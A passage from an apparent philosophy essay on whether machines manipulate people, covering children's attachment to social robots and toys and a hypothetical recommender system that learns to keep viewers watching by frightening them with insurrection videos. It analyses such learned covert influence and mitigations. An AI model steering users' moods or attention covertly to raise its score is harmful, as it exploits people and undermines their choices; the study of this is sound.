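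Most of the children thought the robots were "sort of alive". In Turkle's earlier research, children had judged computers and electronic games by what they could do, such as solving a puzzle. The children at MIT cared more about whether the robot wanted to communicate with them and liked them. It didn't bother them that both robots were visibly plugged in. But several set limits on the friendship. Steven, thirteen, said that Cog could be a friend but not a good one, because it had no heart and couldn't feel pain. His friend Philip agreed that it could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak".

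### Showing the children how Cog worked

Scassellati thought it wrong to let children go home believing that Cog was a living creature, so thirty of them had a second session after playing with it. He explained how the robot processed information and showed them the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed its camera images. Then each child controlled Cog's movements from a computer. Some of the researchers expected the children to think of Cog less as a creature with feelings afterwards.

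The session had very little visible effect. Turkle writes that within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. Nine-year-old Blair had said that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. She enjoyed driving it, and afterwards told a researcher that losing its arm had probably hurt its feelings. When the researcher pointed out that this time she had been the one moving it, Blair replied that it had felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". The explanation strengthened the attitude of a few children who had treated the robots as mechanisms from the start.

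Turkle and colleagues liken Scassellati's explanation of Cog to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions. She might believe it, and even find it interesting, but she would go on treating him as her friend. The comparison also suggests a weakness in the debriefing, because facts about cameras and motors don't by themselves show a nine-year-old that a robot has no feelings, any more than facts about neurons imply that a friend has none. In their account, Scassellati explained how Cog worked but not what it lacked.

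The study was small and brief, so it is hard to say what caused the children's attachment or how long it lasted. Like Breazeal's own trials, it had no blank-faced Kismet for comparison, and some of the attachment may have been excitement about a day at MIT. The families had volunteered, and the adults sometimes spoke of the robots as if they were people, for instance by suggesting that a child try to get Cog to wave at her. A single visit also couldn't show whether Jonathan still minded a week later. The study does show that some children can hear a careful explanation of a robot and keep attributing feelings to it.

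In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested a blunter explanation in a controlled experiment with 144 children aged eight and nine in the Netherlands. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that chatted, played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she chatted about topics such as fairy tales or football. She told the other half things like "Nao doesn't feel anything!" and turned the robot round so they could see it carry on talking in the wrong direction. Another researcher then asked the children to rate statements from 1 to 5.

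| What the children rated | Average when told what Nao lacks | Average when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao thinks, chooses and has feelings | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| I can trust Nao | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Nao feels like a friend | 3.75 | 3.89 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The children who heard that Nao had no feelings mostly accepted this. They trusted Nao a little less than the other children did, but felt about as close to it.

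van Straten and colleagues say that their results contradict the 2001 study, and they suggest that the content of the explanation may account for the difference. They may be right, though some of the children may simply have been repeating what they had heard. An adult had just told them that Nao couldn't be happy or sad, and one of the statements they then rated was that Nao could be happy and angry. The researchers anticipated this worry and included a second measure of how human the robot seemed, with less similar wording. Scores on that fell too, from 3.53 to 2.22.

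Two more experiments complicate the result about closeness. In one, van Straten and colleagues let some of 168 children see that a person was operating the robot. Those children thought it less autonomous and less human, but felt as close to it and trusted it as much as the other children did. Roughly the same thing happened when children controlled Cog. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children met a robot that either did or didn't talk about its limits and about being a machine. Hearing this reduced both closeness and trust. So disclosure can weaken a child's attachment, but the effect seems to depend on what the child learns and perhaps on who tells her.

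This makes it harder to defend the idea that disclosure removes manipulation. That idea follows most naturally from the hidden-influence account, since an influence that a person understands is no longer hidden. But a child can know how a robot works, and even that it feels nothing, without knowing that someone designed its expressions to make her respond. The Dutch experimenter didn't tell the children this, and Scassellati isn't described as doing so in his session. If someone did tell them, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it might still affect them.

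The trickery account raises a different question, whether the feelings that remain are mistaken. A child who knows that a robot is a machine can be fond of it without being mistaken, but she would be mistaken to feel guilty about leaving it alone or hurt because it didn't like her. The Dutch questionnaire of 2020 measured closeness and trust, but not guilt or hurt, so it doesn't show whether Estelle would have felt better if someone had told her that Kismet couldn't dislike anyone.

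### From a displayed need to a felt duty

Kismet and Cog stayed in the laboratory, but toy makers had by then produced simpler relational artifacts that children could keep in their bedrooms and carry in their pockets. The Tamagotchi, which the Japanese company Bandai launched in 1996, was a small creature on a screen inside a plastic egg. Its "Happy" and "Hunger" screens showed hearts that began empty, and the child filled them by playing with the creature or feeding it. In the instruction booklet, Bandai promised that a Tamagotchi kept full and happy would grow into a cute "cyberpet" and warned that a neglected one would become an unattractive alien.

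In Japan, a Tamagotchi died if its owner neglected it badly enough, and owners of some versions could send it to a virtual graveyard. The American version instead became an angel and returned to its home planet, and the child could press a reset button to get another. The Tamagotchi's hearts worked much like Kismet's drives, but Kismet could get too much attention, while Bandai told children that the more hearts they filled, the more satisfied the creature would be.

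Furby, the toy craze of 1998 and 1999, was a furry creature with large eyes that at first spoke only "Furbish". Its program gradually replaced Furbish with a set of simple English phrases, whatever language the child spoke, but the toy seemed to be learning English from the child. Turkle and colleagues report that most children between five and nine believed they were teaching it. Furby's apparent learning fits the trickery account better than anything Kismet did, because the makers designed the toy to give children a false belief about their own part in its progress.

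Hasbro introduced My Real Baby, a robotic doll, in 2000. Its owner had to work out what it needed from its sounds and expressions. It descended from an iRobot doll called Bit. Rodney Brooks, who founded iRobot and directed the laboratory where Kismet was built, wrote that an upset Bit stayed upset until someone soothed it or it fell asleep after minutes of "heartrending crying". A hungry Bit stayed hungry until someone fed it. If someone kept bouncing a happy Bit, it giggled more and more until it became overtired and upset.

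A Tamagotchi couldn't force a child to feed it, but she felt a duty to because the toy's condition depended on how she treated it. It displayed a need, and when she met that need, it visibly did better and she took the credit. The children at MIT likewise credited their own patience when Kismet finally spoke. But a child who takes credit when the creature thrives will also feel responsible when it declines. Bandai encouraged this feeling of responsibility by asking on its website, "What kind of virtual caretaker will you be?"

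Looking after the toy then made children fonder of it, which gave them another reason to look after it. Turkle calls nurturance the "killer app" of such machines, meaning that no other feature can compete with it. In one of her studies, thirty children took Furbies home. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Turkle thinks the Furbies had made them feel like successful parents, who would not give up their sick babies. This is plausible, although plenty of children would also refuse to trade a worn teddy bear for a new one.

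People whom the toy had not fooled could also take on the duty of caring for it. Children left their Tamagotchis with their parents during school hours, and the beeping became a familiar noise in business meetings. A father who fed one under the table presumably did so because his daughter would be upset if it died, not because he thought it was hungry. That was a good reason, and an explanation of the software would not have changed it.

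Turkle also describes an 82-year-old woman, Edna, who tried out a My Real Baby while her two-year-old great-granddaughter was visiting. When someone asked Edna whether the doll was alive, she scoffed. Then it began to cry, and she took it in her arms and stroked its face. She may have been playing along for the little girl. Still, her response to the crying didn't depend on believing that anything was wrong.

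### A pretence of friendship

Turkle had followed these toys with interest since the 1990s, and she came to think they were bad for children. In *Why these friendly robots can't be good friends to our kids*, Turkle (2017) urged parents to hesitate before buying a sociable robot, writing that such machines offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". Looking back on the sixty children at MIT, she called their encounters with Kismet and Cog "worrisome".

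Turkle had set out the reasons more fully ten years earlier. The children at MIT hoped for Cog's affection, but Cog did not care about them, and she argues that a relationship depends on what both parties feel. People can let us down too, but they are able to care, whereas the idea of being cared for in return by a robot is "pure fantasy". She thinks robots easily take us in because humans evolved without needing to tell real relationships from simulated ones. Machines push what she calls our "Darwinian buttons" when they make eye contact or follow someone around the room with their gaze.

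In *The Assault on Empathy*, an essay for Behavioral Scientist, Turkle also argues that a child can learn chess from a machine that plays chess but cannot learn empathy from a machine that has none. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* reports that by 2023 she was making a similar case against chatbots sold as companions.

Turkle complains that the machine's apparent affection is false and that growing up with such machines will leave children worse at friendship. The second complaint is a prediction about years of use, which a study of one summer's visits cannot confirm. A child could meet all of a Tamagotchi's many demands for food, play and cleaning without having to wonder whether she had hurt someone or see a quarrel from the other side, so those demands are little evidence against the prediction.

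The usual reply to the first complaint is that children have always pretended. A girl who pours tea for her doll isn't deceived, because she knows the doll can't drink it. Van Straten and colleagues note that children of eight and nine still have imaginary companions and feel close to television characters and animals. They also mention that others have compared robots to stage magic, where people knowingly enjoy an illusion. In a statement from the University of Amsterdam (2021), van Straten concluded that because children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limits, they may be able to benefit from the friendship without anyone "deceiving" them.

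Some of the evidence from MIT supports this reply. Six-year-old Samantha made Kismet a birthday cake out of clay, fed it to the robot and asked, "Was it good?" When Kismet didn't answer, she said "Yep!" for it, as a child might with any doll. Eleven-year-old Fara had not simply mistaken Cog for a person either. She said it was "something you love", like a baby, but easier to forgive than a person because it "doesn't really understand".

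Breazeal also became attached to Kismet, even though she knew better than anyone what was inside it. According to Turkle, she described a sharp sense of loss when she left the laboratory and could not take the robot with her.

Even "sort of alive" may be less of a mistake than it sounds. *As Robot Pets and Dolls Multiply, Children React in New Ways*, a press report on Turkle's research, says children often decided their Furby was alive in "a Furby kind of way", unlike a person or an animal. In *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm*, eleven-year-old Holly watches robots find their way through a maze and says they are alive the way Pinocchio was when he was still a puppet, but are not "real boys". Holly took this comparison from a story, which suggests she knew it wasn't an ordinary way of being alive.

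The comparison with dolls fails when the machine does something the child has not imagined for it. Turkle points out that a doll or teddy bear is passive, so its wishes come from the child, whereas a robotic doll may cry inconsolably or call out "Hug me!" A girl with a rag doll decides when it is hungry and when it has had enough. If she neglects it for a week, she can decide that it forgives her. By contrast, a Tamagotchi beeped during lessons whether or not its owner felt like playing, and some recent AI toys protest when a child says goodbye.

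Children also don't usually keep pretending something that makes them miserable. Jonathan could have imagined that a teddy bear liked him best. He tried something like this with Kismet, hearing friendly words in its babble, but the game broke down when the robot fell silent. Estelle's sulk is even harder to describe as play, because she seems to have really believed that Kismet disliked her.

Knowing play also requires that the child be able to tell what the toy is doing. A boy who teaches his teddy bear to count supplies the bear's answers himself, so he can't be wrong about who is counting. A Furby supplied its own answers, which appeared to show that the lessons were working. It would have learned English without the boy's help, but if he spoke only English to it, he couldn't discover this however long he played.

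## A recommender system that no one meant to be manipulative

Furby's makers decided that it would switch from Furbish to English, and Breazeal decided which of Kismet's drives would make its face look sad. A recommender system is the software that picks the next video, post or advertisement for each user of a service such as YouTube, and its designers make fewer decisions like these. They choose a score, such as minutes watched, and the software learns from users' behaviour what raises it.

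In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest in a video by how long someone watches before scrolling on or closing the app, and interest in an advertisement by how often people click on it. After some training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. Both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer did not foresee this, and had expected the algorithm to direct people to things they already cared about.

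The algorithm chooses videos to increase viewing time and clicks, which earn the company advertising money. A viewer can see the videos it shows her, but she can't see that it picked the next one because viewers similar to her keep watching when they are afraid.

The engineer wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, and the algorithm doesn't seem to have intentions at all. Yet the viewers who hated the videos may seem to have been manipulated into watching them, and perhaps into buying a gun. Either manipulation doesn't require an intention, or the people responsible manipulated these viewers without planning to, or nobody manipulated them.

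### A test that leaves out intention

According to Pepp and colleagues, most philosophers who write about manipulation think a manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent. Some accounts define manipulation only by the influence itself. Anne Barnhill's, for example, requires that the influence make a person fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against her own interests. Allen Wood holds that the free market and the institution of advertising manipulate people even when no person or group does.

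The Instagram algorithm easily counts as manipulative on theories like these, but so do many things that shouldn't. Daniel, another invented character, has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks a lot like his ex and feels a strong urge to get drunk. The stranger's looks have bypassed Daniel's reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Pepp and colleagues add the example of Jane, who has avoided cracks in the pavement since childhood and mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it would be odd to call it manipulative.

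They therefore propose that a behaviour or feature of something, whether a person, an animal, an institution or a machine, manipulates people only if it meets two conditions:

- It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
- It is there partly because it tends to influence those people, or others relevantly like them, in that way.

The stranger would look the same if Daniel had never touched a drink. But the algorithm shows the insurrection videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would have rationally chosen to. The test also covers people who manipulate others without realizing it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but she gives the presents partly because they have that effect.

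It is hard to establish why the algorithm shows what it shows. It favours whatever people watch for longest, and an hour that someone regrets raises the score as much as an hour she is glad to have spent. If a million people watch a long film about whales because they love whales, the film rises in the rankings because it too added viewing time. To apply the test to a real system, one would need to know whether unwanted watching helped raise the score, and so how long people would have watched if they had chosen rationally. Pepp and colleagues can stipulate the answer in their story, but a regulator would have to find it out.

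Flowers help show whether the test counts too many things as manipulation. A flower has its colour and scent partly because they attract bees, so it meets the condition about why the influence is there. Whether it manipulates the bee then depends on whether bees have any rational decision-making to bypass, and most people would say they don't. An ordinary flower also provides the nectar the bee came for, but some orchids imitate a female bee and give the visiting male nothing, which looks much more like a trick. Anyone who calls that manipulation must accept that a plant can manipulate, and the test excludes the orchid only if bees don't reason.

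### Manipulation without a manipulator

In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt deny that an algorithm can manipulate anyone. In their view, only a being capable of intentional action can manipulate or be manipulated, though the manipulator need not intend to manipulate. A manipulative person may do it without noticing, but only while doing something else on purpose, so she couldn't manipulate anyone while asleep.

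Sandis's cats qualify. They sometimes lure him towards the food bowl deliberately, but they also influence him with high-pitched purrs, without controlling the pitch or understanding that it sounds urgent to humans. Flowers presumably don't qualify, since they do nothing intentionally.

People who think that manipulation needs an agent often conclude that the makers and users of a machine are the real manipulators. Marcia Baron similarly says that we should speak of advertisers, rather than the institution of advertising, as manipulating people. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, however, write that neither algorithms nor their designers and engineers manipulate people, because both only make manipulation possible.

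They think online manipulation emerges from the intentional acts of many people, which software detects and amplifies. They imagine uploading their own chapter to Academia.edu, a website for sharing research, and tagging it with twenty keywords. The site pushes it to everyone who has listed one of those topics as an interest. The uploader has nudged those readers slightly, and the readers have helped steer themselves by listing their interests. When millions of people post, click and argue like this, fears and quarrels can grow until nobody controls them. Someone with bad intentions is usually an opportunist who notices a fear already spreading and adds to it.

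This brings in people whom the Instagram story mostly leaves out, such as whoever made the insurrection videos and whoever paid to advertise the guns. They had intentions, and the algorithm matched their videos and ads with viewers. The viewers' fears also predated the algorithm.

However, this position is hard to hold consistently. Cappuccio and colleagues deny that algorithms manipulate, but they also write that online systems "can and often do manipulate the political opinions" of users. And if only agents can manipulate, it is unclear how manipulation can emerge from a crowd even if no one in it is manipulating anyone. They answer that it is a form of collective action, and mention orchestras when discussing such action. But the members of an orchestra intend to play together, whereas Instagram's users don't intend to frighten one another into watching more videos.

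A system may also learn a trick that doesn't depend on a crowd. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a recommender could learn to steer people into a long series of videos, because people who have spent hours on a series tend to feel they should finish it. Suppose a system learned this about one man from his viewing history and kept him up until three every morning. If no one at the company had foreseen it, there would be no manipulator on the agent-based view, even though a friend who did the same on purpose would clearly be one. The trickery account has the same gap, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, because it requires someone who is trying to induce a mistake.

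### Recklessness, and the android in Ex Machina

On Baron's own account, a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, and her way of doing it must show too little concern for that person as an agent. She needn't think of it as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe this as an aim combined with recklessness about the means.

The Instagram engineer intended people to watch. If he had reason to expect that the software might keep them watching in ways they would object to, and released it without checking, he was reckless. On Baron's account he would have manipulated them, even though he never planned to show anyone a call to insurrection. If nothing could have warned him, he didn't manipulate them.

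Klenk's carelessness account likewise shifts attention from what manipulators intend to what they fail to do. It could count the engineer as a manipulator earlier, when he chose minutes watched as the score because it was effective, without caring whether the videos would show viewers a reason for anything. That seems too early, because he would be a manipulator even if his software went on to show only videos of whales.

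Both ideas are harder to apply to the algorithm than to the engineer. Pepp and colleagues point out that a rock also shows no concern for anyone. A lack of concern is a failing only in something that ought to have shown more, and it is doubtful that an algorithm ought to show any.

Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, discusses the 2014 film *Ex Machina*, in which an android called Ava pretends to have romantic feelings for Caleb, an engineer. He falls in love with her and helps her escape from her creator, and she leaves him to die. Klenk asks whether Caleb, the victim, was manipulated, rather than whether a machine can manipulate. He thinks we can answer his question without knowing what kind of mind Ava has. He imagines a version of *Othello* that differs only in that Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and whatever was wrong with how Othello came to be jealous would still be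 wrong.

On this account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago lied to Othello, who was entitled to the truth, and the lie led Othello to kill Desdemona. If a bad dream had made Othello suspicious, the killing would have been just as terrible, but nobody would call it manipulated. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it.

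The account gives sensible answers about Daniel, whom the stranger did not wrong, and probably about bees, if a flower owes them nothing. It also lets us say, without first deciding who manipulated him, that the man who stays up until three was manipulated. But we still have to identify the injustice. When one person manipulates another, Klenk can point to the manipulation itself. In the Instagram case that would be circular, because whether anything manipulated the viewers is what is in dispute. A better candidate is that the company profited from their fear without giving them a fair chance to notice. That may well be unjust, but then the company's conduct explains why we call the viewers manipulated, and the algorithm was only the means it used.

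### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't propose a single definition of manipulation. They identify four things that people look for when they use the word, and ask how one might measure each of them in a machine:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people in some way would raise the score that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system reliably acts on that incentive, and not just by chance.
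- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves people worse off.

An incentive can exist even if no one designed it. Suppose a recommender has only two kinds of video, and viewers are either calm or alarmed when they open the app.

| Video shown | Minutes a calm viewer watches | Minutes an alarmed viewer watches |
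|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 3 |
| Insurrection | 4 | 9 |

Suppose also that an insurrection video leaves a calm viewer alarmed on later visits, while a cooking video doesn't change anyone's mood. A woman who is calm at the start opens the app five times. If the software maximizes her viewing time on each visit separately, it shows her cooking every time, and she watches for 25 minutes in all. If it maximizes her total over all five visits, it shows her insurrection videos from the start. She watches for a minute less on the first visit but for nine minutes on each of the other four, for a total of 40.

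Carroll and colleagues represent this with a causal influence diagram, which has three kinds of nodes, for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the score. Arrows show what affects what. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from its decisions, through that thing, to the score. In the example, the path goes from the choice of video to the woman's mood and from her mood to the minutes she watches later. If the score counts only the current visit, there is no such path, because her changed mood affects only later visits.

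By 2023, several platforms seemed to be considering scoring long-term results instead of single recommendations. One of the original reasons was to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that the change could reward manipulative strategies that take longer and are harder to see, as it does in the example.

An incentive doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it, since the system may have had too little data or training to learn which behaviour is rewarded. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent. They define it functionally, by how a system works rather than whether it is aware of anything. A system intends a behaviour if, in performing it, the system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective.

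They mention a more precise version by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and predicted from its model of the world that no alternative would score better. If the Instagram algorithm predicts how long a person will watch each video and shows her the one with the longest predicted time, it intends her to watch. That doesn't mean it intends her to be afraid, because its model may not represent fear. The algorithm would then have the aim that Baron requires and would ignore how it achieved that aim, but it wouldn't have the kind of mind that could be blamed for recklessness.

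A definition of manipulation that left out intent would also count accidents. Learning systems often take random actions to gather data on the effects. If a system randomly shows a calm woman a single frightening video, that may be profitable, covert and harmful, but it isn't part of any pattern.

Covertness is hard to define in a machine because a person may not know how the system makes its choices, how its designers trained it, or even that it exists. Carroll and colleagues don't think any general rule settles which kind of ignorance matters. Your friends know what they are doing when they leave articles about calories where you will see them, but in the Instagram case even the engineer doesn't know about the influence, so it may be hidden from everyone.

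To judge harm, we have to compare how a person is with how they would otherwise have been, and it is hard to choose the right comparison. Without the algorithm, the woman might have seen videos in the order people posted them, gone to a rival app, or gone to bed. Influence isn't bad in itself. A program that picks maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what pupils believe about maths.

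### Changing the world to see what the system was after

A system's behaviour alone may not show whether it was aiming at its effect. The recommender may keep showing insurrection videos because they alarm people, or because it has hardly any other videos to show. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to tell such cases apart. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world.

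The main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can head left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left only 30 per cent. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts heading left, which shows that its choice depended on where the cheese was. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it stops the water.

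The same method works on the invented recommender. Suppose an experimenter simulates viewers who calm down completely between visits, so that an insurrection video no longer affects their mood at the next one. Five insurrection videos now lead to 20 minutes of viewing, and five cooking videos still lead to 25. If the software is retrained on these viewers and switches to cooking, it had been showing insurrection videos because of their effect on people's moods. If it keeps showing insurrection videos, there is another explanation. The test also helps check whether an influence meets Pepp and colleagues' condition that it be there partly because of its effect.

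The experiment works only if the software can learn again. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained system whose rules are fixed is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

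This suggests that whatever aims at people's attention on Instagram includes the algorithm, its retraining, and perhaps the staff who try out new versions and keep the ones that score well. Carroll and colleagues note that repeated retraining and adjustment could push a system towards strategies that raise long-term profits, even if each version optimizes only for the next click. If so, the choice between blaming the algorithm and blaming the company may be partly false.

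The same reasoning makes flowers look purposeful. A single flower wouldn't change its scent if bees came to prefer a different one, but over many generations its descendants might. So a flower together with its evolution would be an agent, much as a thermostat together with its designers is. Passing this test therefore can't be enough for manipulation, and Kenton and colleagues don't offer it as a definition of manipulation.

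The method also has technical problems. It represents a situation with ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes, and "mechanism" variables for the rules behind them, such as how the mouse decides. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that one can often describe the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm may find an agent in one description but not the other. The method is also theoretical, and an auditor could not apply it to a working system. The invented recommender is easy to test because it has only two videos and two moods, and nobody has such a simple list for Instagram.

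### Design, redress and blame

An engineer can stop a recommender from frightening people without deciding whether it manipulates them. Carroll and colleagues describe two main approaches. Designers can remove the incentive, for example by heavily penalising the system for changing people in certain ways, or hide it by training the system on a false model in which its choices don't affect people's moods. The invented recommender would then show the calm woman cooking videos, because the false model would predict no later gain from alarming her.

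Platforms could also ask people what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask its users how many hours they would like to give Facebook over the coming month, and adjust its recommendations accordingly. It could ask afterwards whether they approved of how the system had changed them. Pepp and colleagues' test depends on how much people would have watched if they had chosen rationally, and the answers would be some evidence of that. But sometimes the change itself causes people to approve of it, and a platform that earns more the longer people watch has a financial reason not to ask.

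Redress depends more on how manipulation is defined. Suppose the man who stays up until three wants the company to stop or to compensate him. If manipulation requires an intention, he has to prove what somebody intended. Pepp and colleagues think this is a reason to prefer a concept without intentions, since regulators would otherwise have to make fallible but legally binding judgements about people's inner states. They admit that their concept may not be the one people already have. They recommend it because it picks out things that influence people repeatedly and systematically, which a rule could address, and not things like streaks of mud, which would be pointless to regulate.

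*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests keeping the word "intention" and attributing an intention to the system based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects someone could have foreseen. The last basis is close to what Baron calls recklessness. It would help the man's case if a competent engineer could have predicted what would happen to him, but "intention" would then mean something closer to negligence.

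He would also have trouble proving what the system did. Companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests their software had learned to promote them. But users also share angry posts, and publishers write them because people read them. Outsiders can rarely tell these causes apart, because they can't examine the software. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation code, it left out the trained weights a researcher would have needed to check for manipulation.

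The algorithm is a poor target for blame, because it can't feel regret or suffer consequences. Most of those who favour calling it the manipulator deny that doing so excuses the people responsible for it. In their piece for Cardiff University, Pepp and colleagues write that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers.

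Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt spread the responsibility more widely. They compare such software to a waiter who brings you the only menu and makes suggestions according to the instructions for his shift. If the fish is bad, the chef or the restaurant's buyer is more likely to be at fault, and prosecuting the waiter would be neither fair nor effective. They think that regulating the media is important but not enough, and that societies also need better education and less inequality. The comparison suits software that passes on what other people supply, but it suits the Instagram algorithm less well, because the algorithm learns from what kept previous users on the app, and the company earns more the longer people stay.

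The engineer's ignorance also can't excuse the company for ever. Perhaps nobody at Instagram could have guessed in the first month what the software would do. But if someone there then sees which videos keep people watching and leaves the software running because they are watching longer, that decision explains what happens in the second month, even if the algorithm has no intentions.

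## Whether Kismet manipulated people

Kismet's designers planned in detail how it would influence people and wrote down what each expression was for, whereas nobody at the imagined Instagram planned for its software to frighten people.

Suppose a visitor to the laboratory has played with Kismet for fifteen minutes and gets up to go to lunch. When Kismet loses sight of her face, its own face turns sad. She sits down again and stays for another ten minutes, much as you did at your friend's flat.

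### The visitor who sat down again

The visitor could see Kismet's face and could easily have found out what it was for. According to Time's *The Machine Nurturer*, the people who worked with Kismet called its way of luring visitors over an "attention-getting display", and they evidently didn't mind a journalist knowing. The article also mentions a computer attached to the robot that showed its three drives as bar graphs, so someone watching the screen could have seen the bar for the social drive grow as the face fell.

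If manipulation is hidden influence, the designers probably did not manipulate this visitor. Susser and colleagues ask whether a person could easily become aware of the influence, and that was probably easier here than almost anywhere else. But she could see the robot's face without noticing how it affected her. The people in Reeves and Nass's experiments were polite to computers and later denied it, and this visitor may likewise tell herself that she stayed because she wasn't hungry yet. A six-year-old would have learned very little from a bar graph. For visitors like these, the influence may well have been hidden.

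Whether the sad face was a trick depends on what the visitor took it to mean. The face accurately reflected Kismet's social drive, so she was right if she thought the robot was short of company, but wrong if she thought it was unhappy.

Breazeal and Scassellati wanted people to believe that their robot had desires. By Breazeal's standards that belief need not be false, because she meant desires only in a thin sense. Something she wrote in 2003 is harder to defend. She explains that people behave more consistently, and so are easier for a robot to learn from, if they believe that Kismet "shares the same meanings" as they do. She thought it critical that people treat Kismet as fully socially responsive "before it is genuinely so", which means that, on her own view, the belief that would help her robot was not yet true.

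The same goes for sympathy. In Breazeal's table of emotions, the function of sorrow is to evoke sympathy, although she didn't think Kismet could suffer. On Noggle's account, whether someone is manipulating others depends on the manipulator's own standards. Breazeal was therefore a manipulator if she wanted people to feel sorry for Kismet as they would for an animal in distress, but not if she wanted the kind of sympathy that an audience feels for a cartoon character. She did admire animators, and she notes that their audiences are willing to "suspend disbelief". But a film continues regardless of what its audience feels, whereas Kismet's visitors were supposed to act on their sympathy. The trickery account therefore seems to count mildly against the designers.

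The best evidence on whether Kismet's sad face put pressure on people is a study of five women aged 23 to 54, who spoke to the robot in English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian. Breazeal and her colleague Lijin Aryananda asked them to praise Kismet, call for its attention, soothe it and scold it, and to signal when they thought it had understood. When one woman's scolding made Kismet dip its head, she went on in a lower and lower voice until it frowned, and only then stopped. Breazeal reports that when a scolding worked, several of the women would often stop at once, look at the experimenter in anguish and say they felt "terrible" or "guilty".

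A face that makes adults apologise to a machine exerts some pressure. But these women had been instructed to scold Kismet, and it is probably easier to feel guilty about harsh words than about leaving a robot to go to lunch. The sad face was also the signal that they had completed the task, so stopping when they saw it doesn't show that they yielded to pressure. One of them had often played with Kismet before, and none of them scolded a robot with a still face for comparison.

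The visitor on her way to lunch could easily leave. Unlike the doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, Kismet couldn't make life awkward for anyone who refused it. On the pressure account, its sad face was only weakly manipulative, less so than your friend's sulk, and it didn't manipulate a visitor who merely found it funny.

On the carelessness account, whether Kismet manipulated people depends on why Breazeal chose its expressions. She worked to make them informative. When people with little or no experience of Kismet watched videos of it and picked a word for each expression, they identified sorrow 86 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent by guessing. If people had been unable to tell from its face what the robot needed, she would presumably have changed the face, because they couldn't have met the need. It doesn't matter that she wanted visitors for her own project. Klenk points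 out that a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine manipulates nobody, even if he doesn't care about the aims of everyone who reads it.

But the bar graphs gave the same information about the drives. The face was quicker to read, and it also affected people's feelings. Breazeal writes that she gave Kismet the responses that "most strongly encourage people to interact with it as if it were an infant", so she chose them for their effect. The face did reveal some real reasons to stay, for example that the game would start again if the visitor sat down. Loneliness would have been another reason only if Kismet had been lonely. Breazeal took more care to make the face readable than to ensure that everything people read there was a reason to stay. To that extent, she manipulated the visitor on Klenk's account too.

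### Why nobody blames a baby for crying

Like Kismet, babies get people to come by looking and sounding unhappy, but nobody seriously calls a newborn a manipulator. The reason babies aren't considered manipulative might also apply to Kismet.

Perhaps babies are innocent because they don't intend to influence anyone. Breazeal and Scassellati cite experiments by the psychologist Kenneth Kaye, which suggest that a young infant doesn't know what his expressions mean to his mother or how to use them to get a particular response. Similarly, Breazeal says that Kismet did not reason about other people's emotional states, so it can't have planned to make the visitor feel sorry for it.

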